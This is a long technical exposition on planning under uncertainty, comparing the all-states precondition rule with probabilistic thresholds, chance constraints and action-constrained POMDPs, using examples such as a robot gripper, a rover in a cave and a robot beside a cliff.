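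The proof arranges all possible executions of a plan in a tree. Each node records a belief state and the current position in the plan, and its branches lead to the belief states that might come next. A plan satisfies the definition exactly when every path through the tree ends at the goal. If a plan has no maximum number of steps, its tree has infinitely many nodes. Only finitely many branches leave each node, because an action can lead to only finitely many belief states. By König's lemma, such a tree contains an infinite path. That path never ends at the goal, so the plan does not satisfy the definition.

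Sardina and colleagues argue that the definition is at fault. In their example, an agent with an axe can fell a tree with some number of chops but does not know how many. Chopping is impossible once the tree is down, and their model applies the all-states rule, so the agent must look after each chop before chopping again. The plan to chop and look until the tree is down always works, however many chops the tree needs.

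The agent's belief states do not reflect this progress. At first, the agent knows only that the tree needs at least one more chop. If it chops and sees that the tree is still standing, it again knows only that the tree needs at least one more, so its belief state is the same as before. The infinite path in the proof repeats this step forever and does not correspond to any real tree.

If the agent knows that 100 chops are always enough, each round lowers the number of chops that might remain, so the belief state changes and the plan satisfies the strict definition.

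Sardina and colleagues correct the definition by considering each possible initial state separately. A plan is correct if it reaches the goal from every one of them in a finite number of steps, even if no single limit on steps works for all of them. The old and new definitions agree for plans that have a maximum length.

They then change the example so that the "tree" might be a steel lamp post. The agent now has no guaranteed plan, and the corrected definition gives that result. But the belief states and the transitions between them have the same structure as before, so a planner that works only with these cannot distinguish the solvable problem from the unsolvable one.

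The omelette problem has the same two versions. If the cook knows there are at least three good eggs in the supply, the loop always finishes. If all the eggs might be bad, it may never finish. In both versions, finding a bad egg returns the cook to a belief state of the same form. Sardina and colleagues limit their result to problems without probabilities, and suspect that a planner with probabilities could recognise progress from its belief states alone.

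### How hard it is to decide whether a plan exists

A test can make a particular problem solvable, but allowing tests makes it harder in general to decide whether a plan exists. Complexity theory measures this difficulty by how fast the time or memory needed grows with the length of the problem's description. In each of the four cases Rintanen compares, deciding whether a plan exists is "complete" for its complexity class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

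| What the planner can know | Complexity class | What is enough in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state and the exact result of every action | PSPACE | Polynomial memory |
| The current state at every step, but not the results of actions in advance | EXP | Exponential time |
| Nothing beyond the initial information (conformant planning) | EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |
| Some facts, observed during execution | 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time |

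Complexity rises from the first row to the third because a conformant planner may have to search among belief states, which are sets of states, instead of single states. Observation adds branches because the planner needs a way to continue after every result it might observe. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) proved the result for planning without observation in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, and Rintanen later proved the result for planning with observation.

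Haslum and Jonsson also found that the conformant problem becomes much easier if every action has a single predictable result and no conditional effects. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, however little the planner knows about the initial state. Each action sets the same facts to the same values in every possible state, so the planner's uncertainty can never grow.

This gives modellers a reason to prefer preconditions to conditional effects, although in the bomb problem that choice left the planner with no plan.

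Accepting a plan that might fail does not make it easier, in general, to determine whether a plan exists. If a plan without observations only has to succeed with at least some fixed probability between 0 and 1, such as 90%, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. Rintanen explains that repeating actions may keep raising the probability of success, with no general limit on how long a useful plan might be. When success must be certain, the exact probabilities don't matter, so the planner can use sets of states, of which there are finitely many.

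These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be far easier. CMBP needed only 63 belief states to settle the omelette problem for 15 eggs.

### Optimistic plans and secure plans

Breaking three eggs and serving them works if all three are good. Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001), in *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, call this an *optimistic* plan because at least one possible course of events leads to the goal. Such a plan may be reckless. *Secure* plan is their term for a conformant plan, which satisfies the all-states rule.

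Eiter and colleagues compare how hard it is to decide whether each kind of plan exists. Their planner takes the plan's length as part of its input. If this length can be any number, the question is PSPACE-complete for optimistic plans, as it is for planning with full knowledge. For secure plans it is NEXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time even on an idealised machine that guesses a plan and then checks it. This is thought to be easier than the EXPSPACE of the general conformant problem, because stating a length rules out the longest plans.

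Secure plans are still harder to find than optimistic ones when the plan length is fixed at a small number. Deciding whether an optimistic plan exists is then NP-complete, since it is enough to guess a plan and one favourable course of events. For a secure plan, the planner must also rule out every unfavourable course of events, which puts the problem two levels above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. It is only one level above NP in domains where it is easy to tell whether an action has any legal result.

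Describing the problem differently can avoid some of this computation. In the planning language of Eiter and colleagues, a fact can be true, false or unknown. In one of their versions of the bomb problem, dunking requires the toilet to be *known* to be clear, so the all-states rule becomes an ordinary precondition. There is only one initial state of knowledge and every action changes it predictably, so the optimistic plans are exactly the secure ones. Their prototype planner often solved such versions several orders of magnitude faster.

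The shortcut can lose connections between facts. In the paint problem, the planner never learns the colour of the chair or the table, only that the two match. If the description records both colours as unknown, it loses the match unless the modeller adds it as a separate fact.

A planner can also start with an optimistic plan and repair it. Kakas, Miller and Toni, in *Planning with Incomplete Information*, call such a plan *weak* and list the assumptions it depends on. In one example, turning the key starts a car only if there is petrol in the tank, and the driver does not know whether there is. The plan to turn the key assumes that there is. Filling the tank first makes the assumption true and the plan *safe*.

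Some assumptions concern facts that no action can change. In another example from the paper, the right vaccine depends on the patient's unknown blood type, so the safe plan is to inject both vaccines. In the omelette problem, however, no fixed sequence of actions works in every case, and no action turns a bad egg into a good one, so only a test can replace the assumption that an egg is good.

### Which preconditions are worth checking

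Tests usually take time or other resources, and plans that give the same guarantee can use different numbers of them. The cook could break three eggs into one bowl, test the mixture once, and start again if it is spoiled. This plan also satisfies the all-states rule, because the cook serves only after a successful test. If 95% of eggs are good, it uses an average of about 1.2 tests and 3.5 eggs, while testing each egg separately uses about 3.2 of each. If only half are good, the averages are 8 tests and 24 eggs for the single bowl, and 6 of each for separate testing. The better plan depends on the quality of the eggs and on how much time or other resources a test takes.

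Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, studies this trade-off for plans that are already under way. A driver plans to go from A to C through B, but the road from B to C may become blocked. The driver can pay to find out about the road at various points, or just drive on and see. Just before the road, the value of a reliable check is:

value of checking = probability of failure × (value of the best alternative − value after trying and failing)

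The check is worthwhile if this is more than it costs.

In one of Boutilier's test problems, a plan has three steps, each with one precondition, and completing it is worth 20. Just before the third step, the best alternative is worth 4, while trying that step and failing leaves the agent with 2. Discovering beforehand that the precondition has failed therefore gains 2. Checking subtracts 0.7, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 35%. Each precondition has a 1% chance of failing at each stage, which comes to at most about 3% by the third step. The expected gain from checking is then about 0.06, less than a tenth of the 0.7 it subtracts.

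Checking earlier can be worth more. Before the first step, the best alternative is still worth 12, so discovering then that the third precondition has failed gains 10 instead of 2, and the check is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 7%. But an early check misses anything that goes wrong later. Some failures may also resolve before they matter, such as a traffic jam several hours ahead that clears before the driver gets there.

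Working out the best times to check takes a lot of computation. Boutilier treats the problem as a POMDP, and an exact solution for the three-step plan took 9,608 seconds. Solving a separate small problem for each precondition and combining the answers took under 6 seconds, and the resulting decisions were on average within 5% of the best possible value. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all of these decisions were optimal. The approximate method could also handle a 400-step plan in about four hours.

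The formula also shows how cautious the all-states rule is. Suppose trying the third step and failing is worth −1,000 instead of 2. Even with a failure probability of 3%, a reliable check now adds about 30 in expected value, far more than the 0.7 lost by checking. The worse the failure, the smaller the probability at which checking is worthwhile. The rule corresponds to the limit of an infinitely bad failure, where any chance of failure justifies a reliable check, however large the finite loss from checking.

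The calculations so far assume that a check is never wrong. The sensors in Boutilier's test problem report 30% of failed preconditions as intact, and 10% of intact ones as failed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first precondition has failed. If the sensor reports a failure, the probability that the precondition has failed is still only about 7%, because most such reports are false alarms. If we ignore the later steps, continuing is then worth about 19.3, and the best alternative is worth 12. The agent should continue whatever the sensor reports, so there is no reason to run the check.

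Even if the sensor reports that the precondition holds, there is about a 0.3% chance that it doesn't. That possibility remains in the belief state, so the all-states rule still forbids the action. The rule allows the cook to act after a test only because the model assumes that the test is always right.

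## The gripper that may be wet, and plans accepted on their probability of success

When every sensor sometimes errs, a planner may never be able to rule out every state in which an action's preconditions fail, and the all-states rule then allows it no action. Kushmerick and colleagues built Buridan, a planner that instead looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least the probability the user has set. The robot can try any action in any state, and the outcome depends on the state and on chance, so a badly timed action only lowers the plan's probability of success.

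### Picking up a block

In their main example, a robot has to pick up a block with a gripper that is dry with probability 0.7 and otherwise wet. An attempt succeeds 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% of the time with a wet one, and a failed attempt changes nothing. The user wants a plan that works at least 90% of the time.

If the robot tries at once, its probability of success is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.665 + 0.150 = 0.815

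The robot can also dry the gripper first, which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the gripper as it was. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the plan succeeds with probability

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.893 + 0.030 = 0.923

With a threshold of 0.8, both plans qualify. With 0.9, only the plan with drying does, and with 0.95 neither is good enough.

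Buridan finds the second plan by assessing the current plan's probability of success and, if it is too low, refining the plan and assessing it again. Starting from an empty plan, it adds the pickup, which gives a probability of 0.815. It then looks for a way to make a dry gripper more likely, adds the drying step and stops at 0.923.

A classical planner can treat a condition as achieved once one action is certain to achieve it. In Buridan, several actions may support the same condition, and how much each one raises the probability of achieving it depends on how their failures are related. With the numbers above, two attempts to pick up the block without drying the gripper also succeed with probability 0.923, because the second attempt often works when the first fails. Drying once and trying twice gives 0.983. But Kushmerick and colleagues also describe a car that starts whenever its battery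 is charged. A driver who doesn't know whether the battery is charged gains nothing by planning to turn the key twice, because the second turn fails in exactly the same states as the first. Buridan therefore has to reassess the whole plan after each change.

No number of attempts makes success certain, so a search for a plan with a success probability of 1 would never end. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that an algorithm for this kind of problem can be guaranteed to find a plan eventually if one exists, but not to stop if none does.

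### If a dry gripper were a precondition

In Kushmerick and colleagues' model, whether the gripper is wet or dry affects the outcome of picking up the block. If a dry gripper were a precondition instead, the all-states rule would forbid the pickup at the start, because the gripper might be wet. It would still forbid the pickup after one drying, when the chance of a wet gripper is 6%, and after three, when it is 0.24%. Because drying can always fail, a wet state stays in the belief state however often the robot repeats the drying, so the planner finds no plan.

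The pickup fails 5% of the time even with a dry gripper, so no fixed sequence of actions guarantees that the robot ends up holding the block. A planner that requires certainty of reaching the goal would therefore reject every such sequence, even if the precondition were removed. A planner can relax the requirement on preconditions without relaxing the one on the goal, and vice versa.

The modeller's choice also changes the probabilities. The table compares the original model, where a wet gripper picks up the block half the time, with one where it never does. In each case the robot makes one attempt, after the given number of dryings.

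| Dryings | Chance that the gripper is still wet | Success if a wet gripper works half the time | Success if a wet gripper never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 92.3% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

With a threshold of 90%, the robot needs to dry its gripper once in the original model, but twice if a wet gripper never works. For a single attempt at the end of a plan, the last column is the same on the no-effect and fatal readings. The two readings differ when the robot wants to try again, because it can do so after a harmless failure but not after one that has burnt out its motor.

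### Known preconditions, uncertain success

Goldman and Boddy (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, relax only the requirement that a plan be certain to reach the goal. The plan must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε, but the agent may carry out an action only when it knows that the preconditions hold. They took the idea from the engineering of risky systems, where engineers who cannot put a value on every possible outcome often specify a small maximum probability of failure over a period of use.

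Their plans branch on observations, and they assume that the agent correctly observes the outcome of every action. With such a plan, the robot could look at the gripper, dry it if it is wet, look again, and dry it once more if necessary. It picks up the block only if it sees that the gripper is dry. This plan succeeds with probability 0.939, so it is acceptable for ε = 0.1. In 1.2% of cases the gripper is still wet after both dryings. The plan has no branch for this outcome, so the robot stops, whereas a Buridan plan with two dryings would still try to pick up the block.

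Goldman and Boddy's own example is a skier who wants to reach a resort called Snowbird and may find the road closed. The chance of a blizzard is 10%. The road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the skier gets through with probability

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.909

The skier looks at the road before driving along it, so the plan never breaks the all-states rule. The plan fails if the road is closed, because it contains no alternative. The obvious improvement is to add a second branch that takes another road to another resort, Park City.

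This branch raises the probability of skiing by less than one percentage point, to about 0.919, because the same blizzard closes both roads. When the road to Snowbird is closed, there has nearly always been a blizzard, so the road to Park City is probably closed too. If the closures were independent, the branch would raise the probability to about 0.992. A planner that assumed independence would therefore accept the plan for ε = 0.05, though it fails about 8% of the time. Goldman and Boddy's simpler algorithm assumes independence, while their more elaborate one builds a probability model alongside the plan and tracks common causes.

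*Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2011) presents Probabilistic-FF, a planner that combines the same two requirements without any observations. It uses an action only if its preconditions hold with probability 1, and accepts a plan if it is likely enough to reach the goal. Much therefore depends on conditional effects, as in the paper's running example. A robot and a block are each at one of two locations. The robot can try to carry the block from left to right, which succeeds with probability 0.7 if both are on the left and does nothing if they are not. Both start on the left with probability 0.63, and the block is already on the right with probability 0.35.

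Suppose the goal is to have the block on the right. One attempt to carry it gives a probability of 0.35 + 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.791. If the robot then goes back to the left and tries again, the probability rises to 0.937. The actions have no preconditions, so Probabilistic-FF can use all of them. If carrying required the robot and the block to be together, the planner could never use that action, because nothing the robot can do makes that condition certain.

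This compromise made long plans feasible. Probabilistic-FF found plans of 100 steps in problems with billions of states. Earlier planners managed plans of 15 to 20 steps in problems with about 100 states, though some of those planners guaranteed the shortest plan.

### A limit on the chance of disaster

A threshold on success counts a missed grasp and a wrecked robot as the same thing. A *chance constraint* separates them by limiting the probability of particular bad events. Khonji and Khalifa (2023), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions*, define it for a POMDP with a set of risky states. The planner maximises expected utility, subject to

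Pr(the agent enters a risky state at any time) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the risk budget. A *constrained POMDP* limits the expected total cost instead. That suits a resource such as energy better than it suits disasters, since a certain loss of 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected cost.

Chance constraints include the all-states rule as a special case. If the only risky state is the permanent failure state that the fatal completion adds, and Δ is 0, the planner may try an action only where its preconditions are certain to hold. A larger Δ allows a probability of failure up to Δ. Suppose that grabbing with a wet gripper destroys the robot's motor. According to the table, the plan needs two dryings if Δ is 5% and three if Δ is 1%, and no plan exists if Δ is 0. The user can still set a separate threshold of 90% for the probability of picking up the block, and both plans meet it.

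It is undecidable in general whether a POMDP has a policy that stays within such a limit. However, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that if some policy keeps the probability of safety above a threshold, a policy with finite memory does too, so the planner only needs to consider policies with finite memory.

### Small risks over long plans

Khonji and Khalifa illustrate the risk budget with a robot that crosses a small grid towards a reward of 100. On the quick route, it has a 10% chance of slipping into a fire at each of two places. The risk of the whole route is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a budget of 0.1 excludes it, even though neither place exceeds the budget by itself. A budget of 0.2 allows the route, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. The detour avoids the fire but goes through mud, and is too slow to reach the large reward before time runs out.

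If each of n steps independently fails with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per step, a plan of 10 steps fails about 10% of the time and a plan of 100 steps about 63%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. To keep the total risk of a 100-step plan at 1%, the risk per step can be only about 0.01%. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a similar bound for a controller that takes M measurements. If the risk in each interval is at most δ, the controller stays safe throughout with a probability above (1 − δ)ᴹ.

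Because survival probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and a planner can treat risk as a kind of distance. In the grid, each 10% chance of slipping has a length of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so the quick route has length 0.211. A budget of 0.2 allows a length of up to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, so the route just fits. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) uses this transformation to handle a chance constraint with ordinary shortest-path search.

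The formula can be badly wrong when failures share a cause. Suppose the robot dries its gripper once and then performs ten delicate operations, each of which fails exactly when the gripper is wet. The chance of a wet gripper is 6%, so treating the operations as independent gives a total risk of 46%. But the gripper stays in the same state for all ten operations, so the true risk is 6%. Adding up the individual risks gives an upper limit whatever the dependence, but here that limit is 60%, and a planner that relied on it might reject a good plan.

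It is also hard to tell whether the risk per step stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a fixed risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. The agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The paper argues that success rates across different tasks cannot show whether it does. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk per step and the other half 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%, but after 20 steps most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the average is about 2.2%. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Repeating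 the same task many times avoids this problem.

### Constraints that apply only at the start

A risk or cost limit can hold when the agent starts but fail to protect it along the way. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show this with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward than tunnel B but has a 50% chance of being rocky. Rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. Before entering, the rover receives a report on tunnel A that is correct 80% of the time.

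If the report is "rocky", the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. If the report is "not rocky", the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a policy of entering tunnel A regardless has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 at the start, which satisfies the constraint. The rover therefore enters tunnel A even after a "rocky" report, when the expected cost is well above the limit and tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It follows from the way the problem is defined, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

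Planning again after the report, with the limit of 5 applied to what remains, is not enough. The rover would switch to tunnel B, but it chose its first action expecting to continue into tunnel A, and may have given up something better. In a simplified version of the problem, the original policy has an expected reward of 12, compared with 10 for committing to tunnel B at the outset. Setting out for tunnel A and changing course later is worse than either.

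Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history of actions and observations:

expected cost so far + expected future cost ≤ limit

After the "rocky" report, this excludes tunnel A. It also affects the first decision, because the planner now accounts for which continuations will be available. In experiments, they compared the new planner with one that applies the limit only at the start, both with and without replanning. The table gives the average reward, followed by the share of runs that broke the step-by-step limit.

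| Problem | Limit at the start only | With replanning | Limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Larger tunnel problem | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Collecting rock samples, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

The step-by-step limit barely lowers the reward in the medium rock problem but lowers it by more than a third in the large one. The algorithm may cause part of that loss, since Ho and colleagues found that it improves more slowly on larger problems.

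The remedy is still much weaker than the all-states rule. After a "not rocky" report, there is still a 20% chance of rocks, but the rover may enter tunnel A because the expected cost is only 2. If the absence of rocks were a precondition, the all-states rule would forbid entering the tunnel after either report. Ho and colleagues consider such worst-case requirements too conservative for agents that are always somewhat unsure of their state.

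When a limit applies throughout a plan, the best action can depend on the history as well as the current state. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies the case where the agent always knows the current state and each state has its own limit on expected future cost. In its example, a process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃, where the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit is 0 from s₁ and 1 from s₂. An agent that considers only its current state must always refuse the reward in case it started in s₁, while one that remembers its starting state can take the reward whenever it started in s₂, which is half the time.

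Surprisingly, memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a roughly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but finding a nearly optimal one with memory takes polynomial time if the policy may exceed each limit by a small margin.

A planner can also enforce a limit during its search. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) describes a method that removes an action from the search tree as soon as the action fails a probabilistic safety test. The planner can then stop at any moment and return an action that passes the test as far as the planner has looked ahead.

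### Failing on purpose, and failing badly

A planner that is allowed some risk of failure can choose to fail when doing so lowers its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice between an action that has zero cost and is always unsafe, and one that has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%. The lowest-cost policy that meets this requirement is to toss a coin between the two actions, which gives exactly a 25% chance of safety at an average cost of 0.5. The agent therefore deliberately takes the unsafe action in half of all runs because it has zero cost.

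This may be reasonable when violations are reversible. If an office may be too warm on a few days a year, its controller can save energy on those days. But for an airline that wants to minimise fuel, the fuel saved by a crash is irrelevant. Schmid and colleagues therefore count only the cost of safe runs, so a policy can't lower its cost by failing. They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely at least 60% of the time. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save effort, and took a long, safe route on the other runs. The new policy lowered the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7.

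Even a planner that never fails on purpose may ignore how bad a failure is. Suppose two plans each fail 5% of the time, one with a loss of 10 and the other with a loss of 10,000. A chance constraint that limits the probability of failure to 5% accepts both. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, recommend measures such as *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. For the worst 5%, it is 10 for one plan and 10,000 for the other. The modeller can instead define the two kinds of failure as separate events, each with its own probability limit, but only if someone has thought of both in advance.

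Majumdar and Pavone also object to planning for the worst case. They write that an autonomous car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". The all-states rule has a similar effect on a robot that can't be certain its gripper is dry: it avoids a 0.24% risk by preventing the robot from ever doing its job. That is excessive if a wet gripper only drops the block, but it may not be if a wet gripper could electrocute someone.

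### Where the probabilities come from

The case for thresholds is weakest when nobody knows the probabilities. In the gripper example, drying once and trying once meets the 90% threshold only if drying works at least 63% of the time. If drying works 50% of the time instead of the assumed 80%, the plan succeeds 88% of the time and the planner was wrong to accept it. The all-states rule can be applied without this figure because it depends only on whether the gripper could be wet.

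One response is to prefer plans that don't depend on the doubtful number. Trying to pick up the block twice, without drying, also succeeds 92.3% of the time and would do so even if the dryer were broken. Another is to plan for a range of models. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) describes a planner for situations where lost resources cannot be recovered. It requires the probability of failure to stay within a set limit under every model that is plausible given the evidence. If drying might work anywhere between 50% and 80% of the time, the robot would have to dry its gripper twice before a single pickup attempt, which would then succeed at least 91.6% of the time. This applies the all-states rule to models, with a probability threshold within each one. If no plan meets the limit, the planner returns the least risky continuation it can find, whereas the all-states rule would return no plan.

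Planners can also use past errors to set a safety margin. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) run planned movements on the real robot and measure how far it strays from the predicted path. From these measurements they calculate a margin that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the robot's deviation on a new problem. The planner then requires every point within that margin of the predicted path to be free of obstacles. In effect, it applies the all-states rule to every position inside the margin and accepts the risk that the robot will leave it.

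The 95% is an average over problems like those the robot has already met. The risk may be higher on an unusually difficult problem, and the guarantee no longer applies if the new problems differ from the old ones. A wider margin makes failure less likely but leaves less room to move. *Terminal Matters* (2026) criticizes fixed thresholds for reaching a goal on the same grounds, because the planner may find nothing if they are too high and may return a poor plan if they are too low. Its planner therefore has no such threshold and uses whatever time it has to make success more likely.

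Using sets of possible states instead of probabilities doesn't avoid such judgements entirely, because the modeller still has to decide which unlikely states, such as a broken motor, to leave out.

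## The robot beside a cliff, and how to rule out dangerous actions in probabilistic planning

A designer may let a robot judge most risks by probability but still want to ban a few actions outright. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues study this with a coast guard robot that has to reach a star without falling off a cliff. The robot does not know where it is, and it can move one square north, south, east or west. The safe ground is a narrow path from west to east with a few dead-end squares branching off to the south, one of which contains the star.

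| Where the robot is | Safe moves |
|---|---|
| Square 1, the western end of the path | East |
| Square 2, the next square | East, west |
| Square 3, the next square, with a branch south to square a | East, west, south |
| Square a and the other dead ends | North |
| The eastern end of the path | West |

Suppose the robot knows only that it is on square 1, 2 or 3.

A standard POMDP has no natural way to ban an action. The model specifies a reward and the probabilities of the next states for every action in every state. From these, the planner computes a *policy*, which assigns one action to each belief state. But a precondition applies to a single square, while the policy must choose one move for all the squares the robot might be on. The planner compares all four moves every time, without excluding any.

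The standard model also does not separate acting from gathering information. Kaelbling (1998) gives the example of a robot that moves forward and discovers that it is in a dead end "because of the resulting crash". A robot cannot safely learn about a cliff this way, because the fall could destroy it.

*Planification de perception et de mission en environnement incertain* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, 2013), a thesis on autonomous helicopters, gives practical examples of such bans. The helicopter may start its automatic landing only below 30 metres. Below that height, it may not fly to another zone, because it could hit a tree or a building.

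### A penalty of 50

The usual workaround is to keep the dangerous moves in the model and penalize them heavily. In an example from Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues, the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the star, safe moves carry no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. With a penalty of 50, the robot still made 139 forbidden moves in 500 simulations. The simulations had a horizon of 50 steps, according to a French version of the paper, *Modélisation de la faisabilité d'action dans le POMDP avec des préconditions booléennes* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues, 2011).

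Before discounting, these moves reduce the total reward by an average of 13.9 per simulation, while the star is worth only 1. The best policy would avoid this loss if possible. A robot that keeps to safe moves receives at least 0, and a move with probability p of a fall is worth at most 1 − 50p, so the robot should risk a fall only if p is below 2%.

The planners in these experiments only approximate the best policy, which may explain some of the forbidden moves, but others may have been unavoidable. A robot that could be anywhere on the map has no safe first move, because only east is safe at one end of the path and only west at the other. A larger penalty does not help when the robot has to move and every move might be fatal.

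Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues object that the right size of the penalty depends on how much reward the best policy can obtain, which nobody knows before solving the problem. An infinite penalty would remove the need to choose a size, but standard software handles infinite values badly. Large finite penalties can also make a robot too cautious. In navigation tests, policies from PBVI, a standard planner, reached the goal less often when the penalty was high.

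A limit on expected cost does not rule out dangerous actions either. Ho and colleagues' rover stayed within such a limit and still entered a tunnel that was probably rocky.

### The all-states rule on the map

The all-states rule needs no penalty. Only east is safe in all three squares where the robot might be, so the rule allows only east. The star happens to lie in that direction, but if it were on square a, the rule would still allow only east, which leads away from the star if the robot is on square 3. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues reject the rule for this reason. The thesis adds that for some belief states the rule allows no action.

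No other method could guarantee a safe arrival on square a with the same information, which the objection overlooks. If every safe move takes the robot exactly one square in the chosen direction, three different starting squares always lead to three different final squares. No fixed sequence of safe moves can therefore end on square a from all three. Because a fall is fatal, the rule excludes only plans that might fail anyway, as in the fatal completion of the bomb problem.

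The objection would be justified if the cliff were a set of harmless walls. Moving west twice, east twice and then south once would take the robot to square a from any of the three squares, but the rule would forbid the first move.

The opposite approach allows any move that is safe in at least one square the robot might be in. The robot could then go east, west or south, but it would fall if it went west from square 1, or south from square 1 or 2.

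### Information that comes too late

Another option is to add the list of safe moves to the robot's ordinary observations. In a POMDP, an observation follows an action, so the robot has to make its first move before receiving any list. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues also object that the planner still compares all four moves, including those the latest list excludes.

The problem with the first move is real, but the second objection is weaker. If the list is always correct and contains only east, the robot can rule out squares 2 and 3, so it knows that it is on square 1 and that going south would certainly incur the penalty. The thesis concedes that this approach guarantees the preconditions if the robot can take an initial observation without moving and forbidden moves carry penalties. The remaining drawback is that the planner treats the list like any other observation and wastes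 time evaluating moves that the list excludes.

### A list of safe moves before each decision

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues propose a separate information step. Before each decision, including the first, the robot receives the exact set of actions feasible in its true state. It uses this set to update its belief state, then chooses an action from the set.

Write U for the set it receives and b(s) for the probability of state s. Let I(U, s) be 1 if U is exactly the set of feasible actions in s, and 0 otherwise. The new probability is

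b̃(s) = I(U, s) b(s) / Σ I(U, s′) b(s′)

where the sum covers all states s′. The formula eliminates every state with a different set of feasible actions and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the robot may also be on another plain path square further east, where it can safely go east or west. It receives the set {east, west}.

| Square | Probability before | Safe moves | Probability after |
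|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | East | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | East, west | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | East, west, south | 0 |
| Plain square further east | 0.1 | East, west | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The robot still does not know its position, but moving west is safe from both remaining squares. If it was on square 2, moving west puts it on square 1, where the next list contains only east. No other square on the map has that list, so the robot then knows where it is. If the star is on square a, the robot can go east twice and then south.

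After each update, all the remaining states have the same feasible actions, so the all-states rule would allow exactly the actions on the list. The remedy therefore satisfies the rule that Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues rejected. It gets the robot to square a because it gives the robot information it lacked before.

### The action-constrained POMDP

Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch formalized this idea as the *action-constrained POMDP* (AC-POMDP) in *Properly Acting Under Partial Observability with Action Feasibility Constraints* (2013). Each observation combines an ordinary observation o, which may be noisy, with θ, the exact set of feasible actions. The robot also receives such a set before its first action.

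The value of the best policy from a belief state b satisfies

V\*(b) = max [ r(b, a) + γ Σ p(o, θ | a, b) V\*(b′) ], over the actions a in A(b)

Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and b′ is the belief state after action a and observations o and θ. The sum covers all pairs of observations. An ordinary POMDP uses the same kind of equation but takes the maximum over all actions, while the AC-POMDP takes it only over A(b), the set of feasible actions. This set is well defined because every state that is still possible has the same feasible actions. If two states had different sets, the latest θ would have eliminated at least one of them.

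The thesis also proves that any AC-POMDP can be converted into an ordinary POMDP with the same two-part observations and a reward of minus infinity for forbidden actions. Any optimal policy for the converted problem is optimal for the original, so the new model doesn't allow better policies than an ordinary POMDP with the same information. Its advantages are that nobody has to choose a penalty and that a planner can use the list to save time.

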